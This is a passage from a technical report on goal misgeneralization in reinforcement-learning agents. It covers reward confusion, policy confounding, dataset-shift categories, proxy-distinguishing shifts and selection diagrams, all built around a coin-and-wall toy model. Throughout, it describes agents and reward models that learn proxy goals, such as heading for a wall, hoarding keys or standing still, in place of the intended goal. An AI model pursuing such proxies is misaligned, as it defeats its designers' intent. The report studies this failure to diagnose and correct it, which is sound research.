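In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks around the same problem. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a good sign of success. A reward model that relies on this sign will also reward an agent for standing still anywhere. The grid's rules are the same in training and testing, so the problem appears only when a policy optimizes the learned reward.

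Chen and colleagues' remedy chooses the run whose ranking would be most informative for the reward model, then inserts it into a sorted list of earlier runs, which yields a comparison with every run on the list. In a task with lava, the average return over five repetitions rose from 8.7 with standard training to 17.7, and the standard deviation fell from 12.8 to 2.0. With standard training, the reward model had learned the right reward in some repetitions and the spurious one in others. Chen and colleagues describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and every method did poorly on a task that involved going to a particular door.

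Reward models make the failure harder to classify. Tien and colleagues point out that in goal misgeneralization the true reward is present throughout training, whereas their policies never received it. The reward those policies did receive was misspecified. But most of the comparisons used to train the reward model were correct, so the reward model itself had generalized badly. The same correlation can therefore enter during either reward learning or policy training, and a developer who examines only policy training may blame the wrong stage.

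Language models face a similar risk, since developers also fine-tune them on examples and preferences. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, warn that the data for such training often contain spurious correlations from biases and accidental features of the dataset. We cannot infer the size of the effect in language models from the robot results, because those reward models were small networks, trained from scratch on a few dozen physical measurements at most.

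### Habits that create their own correlations

An agent's own behaviour can create a correlation between the proxy and the goal that nobody set up in advance. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In the paper's main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour. It gets a reward of 1 at the correct goal, −1 at the wrong one and −0.1 for every step.

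At first the agent wanders, so it can't infer the signal's colour from its location and has to remember the colour. Later it consistently takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. Its location is then enough to determine the correct goal, so the agent can forget the signal without losing any reward.

In the graph, the settled policy has added an arrow from the signal to the agent's first move, and so to all its later locations. Suau and colleagues define the problem by comparing seeing with doing. Let Φ(s) be the part of situation s that the agent's network keeps. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some situation and action a,

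R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward that follows when the agent arrives there by its usual behaviour. The right side is the reward when someone places it there, whatever the signal was. Arriving at the green goal under the best policy always earns 1, but an agent placed there could earn 1 or lose 1.

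To test this, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that pushed agents from one route to the other. With PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience, the return on the icy maze rose and then fell as the agent settled into its routes. DQN, which also reuses stored experience from earlier policies, kept performing well when it could store 100,000 steps but got worse when it could store only 10,000. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones protected the PPO agent in this maze but was not enough in another, where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door.

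*Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, distinguishes the problem from confounding in imitation learning, where the learner plays no part in forming the correlation. This difference affects where we should look for the cause, because a designer could inspect every rule of the signal maze before training and still not find the proxy, which appears only when the agent stops exploring.

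### Keeping only what stays predictive

If a correlation holds in one environment and weakens in another, a learner can use the difference. Invariant risk minimization does this with training data from several environments, where each example is labeled with its environment. It searches for a representation of the input on which a single predictor is the best possible in every environment. A related method, risk extrapolation, penalizes differences in a model's error across environments.

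A variation on the coin-and-wall model shows what such methods can repair. Suppose the agent's view is blurred, so the coin appears on its true side in only 90% of levels, independently of everything else. Half the training levels come from a generator that puts the coin on the wall's side 98% of the time, and half come from one that does so 94% of the time. These numbers and the results below are this report's own.

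Averaged over both generators, the wall's side is right in 96% of levels and the blurred view in 90%. When they disagree, the wall is right about 73% of the time, so a learner that only minimizes its errors always follows the wall. At deployment, where the coin is placed on either side at random, this learner finds it half the time. The wall's reliability changes from 98% to 94% between the generators, while the blurred view's stays at 90%, so an invariant learner would ignore the wall and use the blurred view. Its training success rate would be 6 percentage points lower, but it would still find the coin in 90% of deployment levels.

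If both generators instead put the coin on the wall's side 98% of the time, the wall is just as stable as the blurred view and more accurate, so an invariant learner keeps it and again finds the coin only half the time at deployment. The method detects only variation that the training environments contain. In the original CoinRun training, every level had the coin at the end, so splitting those levels into groups would have revealed no such variation. In Keys and Chests, collecting keys would also pass the invariance test if chests were plentiful in all the training environments.

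Another approach tries to correct for a common cause directly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DSAP*, consider agents that receive a description of their goal along with their observation of the world. A hidden factor, such as the shape of the object to lift, may affect both. This opens what causal researchers call a backdoor path, a route between two variables that begins with an arrow into the supposed cause. If s is the observed state, g the goal and a the action, the path runs from s back to the hidden factor, then forward through g to a. Averaging over the goals blocks it:

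P(a | do(s)) = Σ_g P(a | s, g) P(g)

The learner usually doesn't know how often each goal will occur at deployment, so Wang and colleagues average over causal graphs instead. The agent learns these graphs from its experience of how actions change the world. Wang and colleagues report better generalization than competing methods on several benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues' proof that the agent can find the right graph assumes that the agent observes all the state variables, and that every statistical independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph. De Haan and colleagues rejected a standard method for discovering causes because their imitation setting violated the second assumption. Wang and colleagues also prove that the agent's final representation keeps everything that causally influences the reward. This representation is useful for learning new tasks, but it would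 not stop an agent from hoarding keys, since keys influence the reward.

### A breakdown or a wrong goal

Causal confusion explains why behaviour changes when a correlation breaks, but the new behaviour can take different forms. A car that waits for its own brake light to come on before braking just drives badly. Chen and colleagues observe that earlier work treated causal confusion as a reason agents completely fail to learn goal-directed behaviour, but that it can also make them pursue incorrect goals, as in CoinRun.

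In the mazes of Suau and colleagues, the same mechanism seems able to produce both competent navigation toward a goal and ineffective behavior. An agent that saw green, slid onto the lower route and walked straight to the purple goal would still be navigating well, and we could describe it as pursuing whichever goal lies at the end of its route. An agent that starts beside the door and acts as if it already had the key achieves nothing. The measured return falls in both mazes, so we can't use it to distinguish the two outcomes.

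More careful tests for causal confusion have the same limit. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) looks for this confusion in trained reinforcement-learning agents by changing one feature at a time. Its example is a medical system that has learned to associate arm pain with heart attacks, and so recommends emergency care for a patient with a minor arm injury. Removing arm pain from the system's input would be a mistake, because it matters for patients who do have an injured arm. Gajcin and Dusparic allow the features that matter to differ between situations, whereas de Haan and colleagues had assumed they were always the same.

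The algorithm selects situations that the agent values more highly than any it could reach with its next action. In each one, it sets one feature to an unusual value and lets the agent continue. If the agent fails, it may have relied on a broken correlation, but the change may also have made the task harder or impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach. The algorithm therefore runs other policies from the same starting point, each trained on a different subset of the features. If one of them does much better, the task was possible and the original agent probably depended on the wrong features.

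We can apply this test to the coin-and-wall model by placing the coin opposite the wall. A policy trained on the coin alone earns 1, while the wall-seeker and the memoriser both earn 0, so the test flags both as confused. Checking their inputs directly gives the same result. If we leave the coin on the left and move the wall from left to right, the wall-seeker switches from going left to going right, and the memoriser switches from going left to staying put, so both policies' actions depend on the wall. The two agents end up in different places, but a test for dependence does not show whether either place serves a goal.

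Goal misgeneralization can also occur without causal confusion, as it did in the agent that hoarded keys, which relied on a real cause of its reward. If we find causal confusion in an agent, we can therefore infer that some changes to its surroundings will disturb its behaviour, but not whether its goal or its capability will fail.

### Does scale remove the confusion?

Training larger models on more varied data may not stop them relying on spurious correlations if the data don't record where each example came from. Suppose a model has to predict the coin's side from the wall alone. Half the training levels come from a generator that puts the coin on the wall's side 98% of the time, and half from one that does so 50% of the time, but nothing shows which generator made which level. The model's best prediction gives the wall's side a probability of 0.74, which is wrong for both generators (again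 this report's own calculation). More levels in the same proportions would not change this figure. Including levels from the deployment generator helps only if the training mixture matches the deployment mixture, or if the data record which generator made each level.

Language models first learn to predict a fixed body of text, and its writers often knew things that the text leaves out. People then use these models to act. The online essay *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* suggests that developers may still be partly scaling the wrong thing, because acting well requires predicting the consequences of one's own actions, P(X | do(A)), while a static dataset trains a model to predict P(X | Y).

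One reply is that a large network may infer the hidden variable. If the two generators drew their walls in slightly different shades, for instance, the model could learn to tell the generators apart. Another is that text contains reports of experiments and explanations of causes, and people learn most of their science by reading rather than by repeating the experiments. A modest amount of training through interaction might then be enough to turn this knowledge into good decisions. Larger models may also rely less on shallow correlations, because the true mechanism accounts for more of the data with fewer exceptions.

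Sceptics can answer that static data cannot confirm a guess about a hidden cause the way an experiment can. Further training may also just teach the model the correlations in the new data, without making it any less likely to confuse correlations with causes. How much training through interaction a large model would need is an empirical question, and probably the most important one in the dispute.

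The evidence so far is mixed. In the experiment where the correct option was always A, the larger Qwen2.5 models depended less on the letter than the smallest one. A reader's comment on the Player2 blog credits *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on game-playing by Yue, Salia and colleagues (cited in *Game2Player*, 2026), with showing that deeper networks escape spurious correlations more easily. Another reader asks how the researchers measured causality.

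Tien and colleagues, however, found that a larger reward model did not necessarily lead to a better policy. *CausalGame* (2026) tested language-model agents in games with hidden causal mechanisms. In one family of games, only two runs, about 0.3% of the total, reached the best outcome, and both scored zero for causal reasoning. Giving the agents more computation for reasoning changed the results by less than 1 percentage point, well within the variation between runs. But adding computation for reasoning is different from using a larger model or more training data, so this result does not refute the claim about deeper networks.

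Even a model that can tell the proxy from the intended goal could pursue the wrong one. Training a model to predict well favors learning both the causal structure of its surroundings and the correlations that usually hold in them, since both reduce its errors. An agent could therefore represent the coin and the wall separately, correctly predict what would happen if someone moved either one, and still head for the wall because training hardly ever penalized it for doing so.

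## Is goal misgeneralization a covariate, label or concept shift?

The three standard categories of distribution shift in machine learning are covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. Each has its own correction methods, so a designer who could place goal misgeneralization in one of these categories would know which methods to try.

### Three ways for the data to change

The categories come from supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict a label y from an input x. The joint distribution, P(x, y), gives the probability of every combination of input and label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions in training and in later use. Two factorizations of the joint distribution are possible:

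P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose between them by the direction of causation. In credit-card fraud, the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so x causes y. In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so y causes x. Their definitions are:

- **Covariate shift:** x causes y, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same.
- **Label shift**, or prior probability shift: y causes x, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same.
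- **Concept shift:** the distribution of the cause stays the same, but its relationship to the effect changes. If x causes y, P(y | x) changes. If y causes x, P(x | y) changes.

Both factors can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set these cases aside as rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, but in January it predicts pneumonia for 5%. If there is an outbreak, the disease may still look the same on an X-ray, so P(x | y) is stable, but any given symptom is now stronger evidence of pneumonia.

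The direction of causation affects which factor we should expect to stay fixed. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs. If x causes y, as when altitude affects temperature, a change in P(x) then gives no reason to expect a change in P(y | x). If y causes x, as when someone's intention to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, P(y | x) depends on how common each digit is.

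They also warn that a learned rule may need to change even if P(y | x) stays the same, because training on finite data can favour a simple function that fits well where training inputs are common and badly where deployment inputs are common. This warning applies directly to goal misgeneralization, since heading for the wall is such a function.

### Classifying the coin-and-wall shift

In the coin-and-wall model, let the label be the side the coin is on, since that side earns the reward. The calculations that follow are this report's own.

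Suppose first that the input is the whole layout, W and C together. In training, the two layouts with the coin on the wall's side each have probability 0.49, and the two with the coin opposite each have probability 0.01. At deployment, all four have probability 0.25. The reward rule doesn't change, so this is a covariate shift.

Now suppose the input is only W. The wall is on each side half the time both before and after the shift, so P(x) is unchanged. But P(C = right | W = right) falls from 0.98 to 0.50, so the same event is a concept shift. It is not a label shift, because the coin is still on each side half the time, while the link between wall and coin changes.

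The blurred view of the coin, which shows the correct side 90% of the time, gives two more possibilities.

| Input | Distribution of the input | Coin's side, given the input | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall and coin | apart in 2% of levels, then 50% | unchanged | covariate shift |
| Wall only | unchanged | on the wall's side in 98%, then 50% | concept shift |
| Coin only | unchanged | unchanged | no shift |
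| Wall and blurred view | in disagreement in 11.6% of levels, then 50% | changed | both factors change |
| Blurred view only | unchanged | view correct in 90%, then 90% | no shift |

In the fourth row, when the wall and the blurred view disagree, the coin is on the wall's side 84% of the time in training and 10% at deployment. This looks like the case that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve, yet an agent that used only the blurred view would perform no worse after the shift. The difficulty comes partly from the factorization. The wall is a cause of the coin's position and the blurred view is an effect of it, so neither of the two factorizations matches the causal direction for the whole input. In every row of the table, a single mechanism in the causal model has changed.

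In this model, the wall, a cause, becomes useless for prediction, while the blurred view, an effect, stays reliable, contrary to the common advice that predicting from cause to effect is more reliable. Schölkopf and colleagues' argument shows that such a predictor is robust to changes in the distribution of the cause. It does not cover changes in the mechanism itself, such as the change in the rule for placing the coin.

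In *Projection and Projectability*, a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Corfield points out that the type of shift depends on the choice of variables. Leaving out a relevant feature can produce a dataset shift where including it would have given only a covariate shift. Including an irrelevant feature can create a covariate shift. For example, if the top left pixel of a scanned digit is usually dark in training and usually light later, there is a covariate shift that disappears when we drop the pixel. We need background knowledge to decide which features are safe to drop.

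Training determines some of these choices, because the network's internal representation may discard part of the input. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) discusses an earlier result that a covariate shift on the full input may not be a covariate shift on a representation of it. In general, it is guaranteed to remain one only if the representation is invertible, meaning that the input can be recovered from it. A representation that keeps W and discards C is not invertible. With such a representation, the shift would be a covariate shift on the whole level, which the designer sees, but a concept shift on the input to the layers that compute the action. This may have happened in the real coin agent, since there is indirect evidence that its late representation left out the coin.

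Some methods look for a representation with the same distribution in both environments. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that this is often undesirable, because the training objective can be insensitive to the information that the representation loses. In the coin-and-wall model, a representation that keeps only the wall would meet the requirement, since W has the same distribution in both environments. A representation that keeps only the coin would also meet it, and the training labels favour the coin by just 2 percentage points.

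The published cases do not share a category either. The case of the language models that learned to choose option A is close to a label shift. The letter for the correct answer was chosen first, and the page was then arranged to match. At test the frequency of each letter changed, but a page with its correct answer at A looked much the same as before. The case of the agent that followed an expert partner between coloured spheres is a concept shift, if we take the partner's path as the input and the correct order as the label. The correct order was random in both settings, but the relationship between the partner's path and the correct order changed.

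### The same shift for two different failures

Any of these categories that applies to the wall-seeker also applies to the memoriser. Both agents meet the same levels with the same frequencies, and neither affects where the wall or the coin is. We assign a category by comparing P(x, y) in training with P(x, y) at deployment. If x and y describe only the level, this comparison doesn't involve the agent's policy, so the category can't depend on whether the agent pursues the wall or stops working.

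We could try to include the policy by letting the input be W and the agent's action A, and the label be the reward. The wall-seeker always walks towards the wall, so the distribution of its inputs stays the same, but walking there earns the reward in 98% of training levels and 50% of deployment levels, which is a concept shift. The memoriser walks towards the wall only when the coin is there, so it always earns the reward when it walks and never when it stays. Only the share of levels in which it stays changes, from 2% in training to 50% in deployment, which is a covariate shift.

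Other agents show that this does not separate the two failures. The coin-seeker also undergoes a covariate shift on these variables, because its reward is always 1 and only the share of levels in which it walks towards the wall changes. It therefore falls in the same category as the memoriser, although it has not failed. A memoriser that guesses a side at random in the two unfamiliar layouts, instead of staying put, has lost its capability in those layouts. But when it walks towards the wall, its chance of a reward falls from about 99% to 67%, so the relationship between action and reward has changed, as it did for the wall-seeker.

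The full reward rule never changed for any of these agents. It seems to change when we leave out the coin, and the size of that apparent change depends on how each agent's action relates to the coin's position. So the category can depend on the agent's policy, but we can't tell from the category whether the agent is competently pursuing another goal.

### Choosing a correction

The categories are still useful for deciding how to correct for a shift. A standard method, importance weighting, gives more weight to training examples that will be more common later. Lipton and colleagues give the weight as q(x)/p(x) for a covariate shift and q(y)/p(y) for a label shift, where p is the training distribution and q is the later one.

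With the whole layout as input, a level with the coin on the wall's side gets a weight of 0.50/0.98, or about 0.51, and a level with the coin opposite gets 0.50/0.02, or 25. The weighted training return of the coin-seeker is then 1.00 and that of the wall-seeker is

0.98 × 0.51 × 1 + 0.02 × 25 × 0 ≈ 0.50

These equal their returns at deployment. Weighting widens the gap between them from 0.02 to 0.50, so training would favour the coin-seeker much more strongly. The memoriser's weighted return is also 0.50, so the weights expose both failures but don't distinguish them.

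Choosing the wrong category leads to a correction that does nothing. A designer who assumed a label shift would compare how often the coin is on each side, find no difference and give every level a weight of 1. Weights based on the wall alone would also all equal 1.

Even correct weights only help if the training data contains examples to weight. In the original CoinRun training, the coin was at the end of every level, so levels with the coin and wall apart had a training probability of zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The multiple-choice experiment also fails this way, because options B, C and D were never correct in training. Lipton and colleagues explicitly require every label that occurs later to have occurred in training. Very rare examples can also be missing from a small sample. If the coin and wall are apart in 2% of levels, a sample of 100 training levels has a 13% chance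 of containing none of them.

Another difficulty is that the effect of importance weights on a neural network can fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that this happens when a deep network can separate the training examples into their correct classes. L2 regularization and batch normalization restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of the fading, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached broadly the same conclusion. These results concern classifiers, not agents that learn by trial and error, but they suggest caution about networks large enough to fit every training level. Such a network could memorise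 the correct response to each rare level, after which a larger weight on those levels might do little to make it follow the coin elsewhere.

Label shift can also be measured without labelling new data. Lipton and colleagues measure an existing classifier's error rates on training data, then use them with its predictions on new data to estimate the true frequency of each label. In our case, we can instead choose as the label whether the coin and the wall are apart. If the level generator decides this first and then arranges the level, the change is a label shift, because the frequency of "apart" rises from 2% to 50% while levels with the two apart look the same as before.

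Imagine a classifier that recognizes both kinds of level correctly 90% of the time. If q is the true share of levels with the coin and wall apart, the classifier will flag a share of

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

The classifier flags 11.6% of levels in training. If it flags 50% at deployment, solving for q gives 50%. This would be a warning that the coin and wall had separated, but a designer would build such a classifier only after suspecting that the wall might be a proxy.

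Most methods of this sort need data from the new environment, which makes them what Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, call reactive. A designer without such data must anticipate which mechanisms could change, and can record those expectations in a selection diagram.

### A shift defined by two goals

The definitions of covariate, label and concept shift don't refer to a goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define another kind of shift, the proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, in terms of goals. Their definitions compare an intended goal, R, with a proxy goal, R̃ (read "R-tilde"). V^R(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and V^R̃(π; θ) is its expected return under the proxy.

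The first definition covers harmless levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ)

Training in a non-distinguishing level can never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy optimally. In the coin-and-wall model, suppose the true reward R gives 1 for ending at the coin and the proxy reward R̃ gives 1 for ending at the wall. When the coin and wall are both on the right, the level is non-distinguishing because going right is the only optimal action for either goal.

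The second definition makes the idea of a distinguishing level exact. It uses a threshold, written d here because C already stands for the coin. A level is possibly d-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible intended return by more than d:

V^R(π; θ) < max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − d

When the coin is on the left and the wall is on the right, the best policy for reaching the wall goes right and gets a coin reward of 0, while going left would get 1. The shortfall is 1, so the level is distinguishing for 0 ≤ d < 1.

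The word "possibly" matters when a proxy has several optimal policies. Suppose a level had walls on both sides and a coin on the left. A wall-seeking agent could optimally go either way, but would miss the coin only if it went right. The level is possibly distinguishing, yet an agent that happened to go left would receive no correction.

The definitions also treat the two goals differently. If the designer wanted the coin and the wall was the proxy, a level with one wall, on the right, and a coin on each side would be non-distinguishing, because every agent that reached the wall would also get a coin. If the designer instead wanted the wall and the coin was the proxy, the same level would be distinguishing, because an agent could take the left-hand coin and miss the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose this asymmetry because they want to know whether training discourages pursuing the proxy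 at the intended goal's expense, not the reverse.

If d = 0, every level belongs to one of the two classes. A larger d may leave some levels in neither class, because pursuing the proxy there causes some loss, but no more than d.

The third definition concerns the shift itself. Let α be the probability of a d-distinguishing level in training and β its probability at deployment, with every other level non-distinguishing. The shift is proxy-distinguishing if

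0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1

In the coin-and-wall model, α = 0.02 and β = 0.50, so the change qualifies for any d below 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues focus mainly on more extreme cases, with α close to 0 and β close to 1. In their experiments, they drew a share α of the training levels from the distinguishing generator and the rest from a second generator, then tested only on levels from the distinguishing one.

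If the whole level is the input and the reward rule stays fixed, a proxy-distinguishing shift is a covariate shift, but many covariate shifts are not proxy-distinguishing. Suppose the generator began putting the wall on the right in 90% of levels and still put the coin with it 98% of the time. The layout frequencies would change greatly, but α and β would both be 0.02, and the wall would predict the coin's position as well as before.

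The answer also depends on which proxy we compare with the intended goal. The proxy "go to the right-hand side" fails whenever the coin is on the left. Under the original change, in which the coin becomes independent of the wall, this happens in half the levels both before and after, so α and β are both 0.50. The shift is therefore not proxy-distinguishing for this pair of goals, although it is for the coin and the wall.

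Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can be trained on distinguishing levels once someone has found them, but not that the designer knows the proxy in advance. They also assume that the reward in those levels reliably reflects the intended goal. That assumption fails in the yellow line experiment, where the training reward gave no value for a yellow gem. Their main definitions require the policy to observe the whole level, which would exclude the agent with the blurred view, though they treat partial observation separately.

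Like the three older categories, this definition does not include the trained agent's policy, so the memoriser and the wall-seeker undergo the same proxy-distinguishing shift, with the same α, β and d. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the definition to describe situations in which goal misgeneralization can arise and to prove which training objectives permit it. But the definition does identify the levels in which scoring the two agents on the proxy goal would distinguish them.

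The numbers α and β also leave out why distinguishing levels became more common. In Keys and Chests, a designer could produce the same increase by adding keys or by removing chests. These change different mechanisms, and someone trying to anticipate the failure would need to know which mechanisms could change.

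## How does a selection diagram represent the move from training to deployment?

A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes marking the mechanisms that may differ between two environments. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced these diagrams in 2011 as part of the theory of transportability, which studies when we can compute a quantity in a new environment from data gathered in an old one and limited data from the new one. For a trained agent, the old environment is training, the new one is deployment, and the quantity is usually the agent's return.

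### What a node means, and what its absence means

The designer starts with an ordinary causal graph that fits both training and deployment. If the function that computes a variable from its parents, or the distribution of its noise, might differ between the two environments, they add a selection node, S, with an arrow into that variable. In *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025), these nodes work as switches that set whether the graph describes training or deployment.

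In the coin-and-wall model, only the rule for placing the coin changes, so the diagram needs a single extra arrow, S → C. Moving the switch S from training to deployment replaces the 98% rule with random placement. The arrow W → C stays even though the wall doesn't affect the coin at deployment, because the diagram covers both environments, and a mechanism need not depend on all of its parents in each one.

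Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, define a selection node to mean that a mechanism might differ between environments. An unnecessary node is therefore not an error, although it can prevent us from drawing correct conclusions. Leaving out a node is a much stronger claim, because it means that the mechanism is exactly the same in both environments. A designer who leaves one out by mistake can derive a precise but wrong prediction. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that building a selection diagram generally requires domain knowledge. Training data alone can't show which mechanisms will change later.

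Selection diagrams can also represent the older categories of shift. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim represent a covariate shift with selection nodes at all the input features and none at the label. When the input is the whole layout, the change in the coin-and-wall model is a covariate shift, but a selection diagram can also show that the rule for the coin changed while the rule for the wall stayed the same.

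### Where a node can point when an agent acts

In reinforcement learning, the same few mechanisms operate at every time step. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe them with three equations, which in words are:

action := f_A(state, U)

reward := f_R(state, action, U)

next state := f_N(state, action, U)

U stands for hidden factors that may affect all three. If the agent sees only part of the state, another rule turns the state into an observation. The first state needs its own rule because no earlier state produces it. The experiments described earlier include examples of most of the possible nodes.

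| Node points to | What may differ at deployment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | how a level begins | coins in random places in CoinRun; more keys than chests |
| Transitions | what follows from a given state and action | a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order; ice on the floor of a maze |
| Observations | what the agent sees of a given state | the sphere agent's upside-down view |
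| Reward | what a given state and action earn | a designer who starts rewarding something else |

In goal misgeneralization the intended goal stays the same, so a selection node at the reward would represent a different problem. If the designer started rewarding gems instead of coins, an agent that kept pursuing coins would have an outdated goal, but it would not have learned the wrong goal in training.

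One change in the world can also require several selection nodes. In Park and Lee's medical example, doctors in Boston want to use data from Houston to choose drugs for heart disease. Unrecorded habits such as diet and exercise influence both a patient's blood pressure and whether the patient takes a diabetes drug. If these habits differ between the cities, the diagram needs one selection node for blood pressure and another for diabetes drug use, because the habits are part of the noise in both variables.

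A frozen policy gets no selection node because its mechanism stays the same at deployment. That mechanism is the network that turns observations into actions, together with any random numbers used to choose among actions. Neither the network's weights nor the distribution of the random numbers changes. The agent may behave very differently at deployment, but only because it receives different inputs.

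The action would need a selection node if the agent kept learning, as it did in the tree-chopping game, if an operator changed how randomly it acts, or if the training data came from earlier versions of the agent. The diagram here therefore compares the finished policy's behavior on training levels with its behavior on deployment levels.

The action has no selection node, which means the policy responds to any given layout the same way in training and deployment. This applies even to layouts that never occurred in training, so the policy's response to them is already fixed, although nobody has observed it.

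The standard definition of a selection diagram assumes that both environments share the same variables, so some shifts don't fit it well. In the game with apples, shields and monsters, only the length of the run changed, but a diagram with a copy of each variable for every step would have 25 copies of each in training and 200 in testing. Transport between models with different variables needs other tools.

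### A formula for the return at deployment

Suppose we know how a frozen policy performs in training and want to predict its return at deployment. Let π be the policy, let do(π) mean that we put it in control, and let an asterisk mark probabilities at deployment. In the coin-and-wall model,

P\*(r | do(π)) = Σ_{w,c} P(r | do(π), w, c) P\*(w, c)

The sum runs over the four layouts of wall and coin. The equation is a transport formula, which expresses a quantity in the new environment using data from the old one and any new data it needs. This one takes the agent's success in each layout from training and the frequency of each layout from deployment.

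We can derive it in three steps. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P\*(r | do(π)) = Σ_{w,c} P\*(r | do(π), w, c) P\*(w, c | do(π))

Next, the wall and the coin are in place before the agent moves, so its policy can't affect them, and P\*(w, c | do(π)) equals P\*(w, c). Finally, we replace P\*(r | do(π), w, c) with the training value, P(r | do(π), w, c). This last step is legitimate only if the reward is independent of the selection node once we know the positions of the wall and the coin, with π in control:

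R ⊥ S | W, C

We can check the condition by following every path from S to R in the graph. Knowing the coin's position blocks S → C → R and S → C → A → Z → R. In a third path, S → C ← W → A → Z → R, two arrows meet at C. Such a path is blocked by default, but knowing the coin's position opens it. Knowing the wall's position blocks it again, so the condition holds when we know both positions.

The wall-seeker shows why neither variable is enough alone (all calculations on this model are the report's own). If we know only that the coin is on the right, or only that the wall is, its chance of reward is 0.98 in training and 0.50 at deployment. If we know both positions, its chance of reward in both environments is 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't.

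The original condition, S-admissibility, applies to a fixed action rather than a policy. A set of variables is S-admissible if, after we remove all arrows into the action, the outcome is independent of the selection nodes given that set. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, use this condition to carry causal effects directly from one environment to another. For the fixed action "go right", the coin's position alone is S-admissible, because no arrow runs from the wall to an action set by hand. If the action instead comes from a policy that depends on the wall, the set must include the wall too.

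The rest is arithmetic. All four layouts have probability 0.25 at deployment, and the wall-seeker earns the reward in the two where the coin is on the wall's side:

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.50

With the training frequencies, the same sum gives 0.49 + 0.49 + 0 + 0 = 0.98.

The designer can apply the formula by counting how often each layout occurs in the new environment, without releasing the agent or recording any rewards there. Even without that count, the designer can use the formula to see what the return depends on. If the coin and wall are apart in a fraction q of deployment levels, the wall-seeker's return is 1 − q, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

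The node's position determines what new data the designer needs. In CoinRun, the change affects how a level begins, so a formula that sums over initial levels works the same way. If the transitions had changed, two runs that started identically could develop differently, and the designer would also need to know the new transition rule.

### When training never separates the coin from the wall

The formula requires an estimate of the agent's success in each layout. If the coin and wall were never apart in training, we can't estimate P(r | do(π), w, c) for layouts that separate them, just as importance weighting had no examples to weight. Transportability proofs usually rule out this situation by assuming positivity, which means that every combination of values has a probability above zero. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim) makes this assumption,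 as does Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's work on representations, but the original CoinRun training violates it.

We can still put limits on the deployment return. Suppose the agent always got the coin in training, and half the deployment levels have the coin and wall apart. Its success rate in those levels could be anything from 0 to 1, so its deployment return lies between 0.50 and 1.00. The limits are the same for the coin-seeker, the wall-seeker and the memoriser, because all three would have perfect training records. Adding more training levels of the same kind would not narrow the range.

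When 2% of training levels have the coin and wall apart, the problem becomes sample size, because a sample of 1,000 levels contains only about 20 useful ones. If the wall-seeker missed the coin in all 20, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate in such levels would still be about 14%. Its deployment return could then be up to 0.57, which is still low enough to show that something is wrong.

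Twenty levels provide little evidence about smaller differences, and training provides the least evidence about the levels that matter most at deployment. An error of 0.10 in the estimated success rate for these levels changes the estimated training return by only 0.002, but the estimated deployment return by 0.05.

We can also work out exactly which piece of information is missing when the coin and wall never separate. The agent's success in a given layout depends on three mechanisms:

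P(r | do(π), w, c) = Σ_{a,z} π(a | w, c) P(z | a) P(r | z, c)

The last two are available from training. Early on, the agent sometimes goes to the empty side by mistake and earns nothing, which shows how the reward works when the agent and the coin are in different places. Training does not show π(a | w, c), the policy's response to layouts it has not encountered.

In a game, the designer can obtain this response by building such a level and running the agent in it. Transport formulas can also use the resulting experimental data. But the designer has to know to separate the coin from the wall. A real level contains many other objects and positions, and training may never have separated most of them.

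### What completeness guarantees

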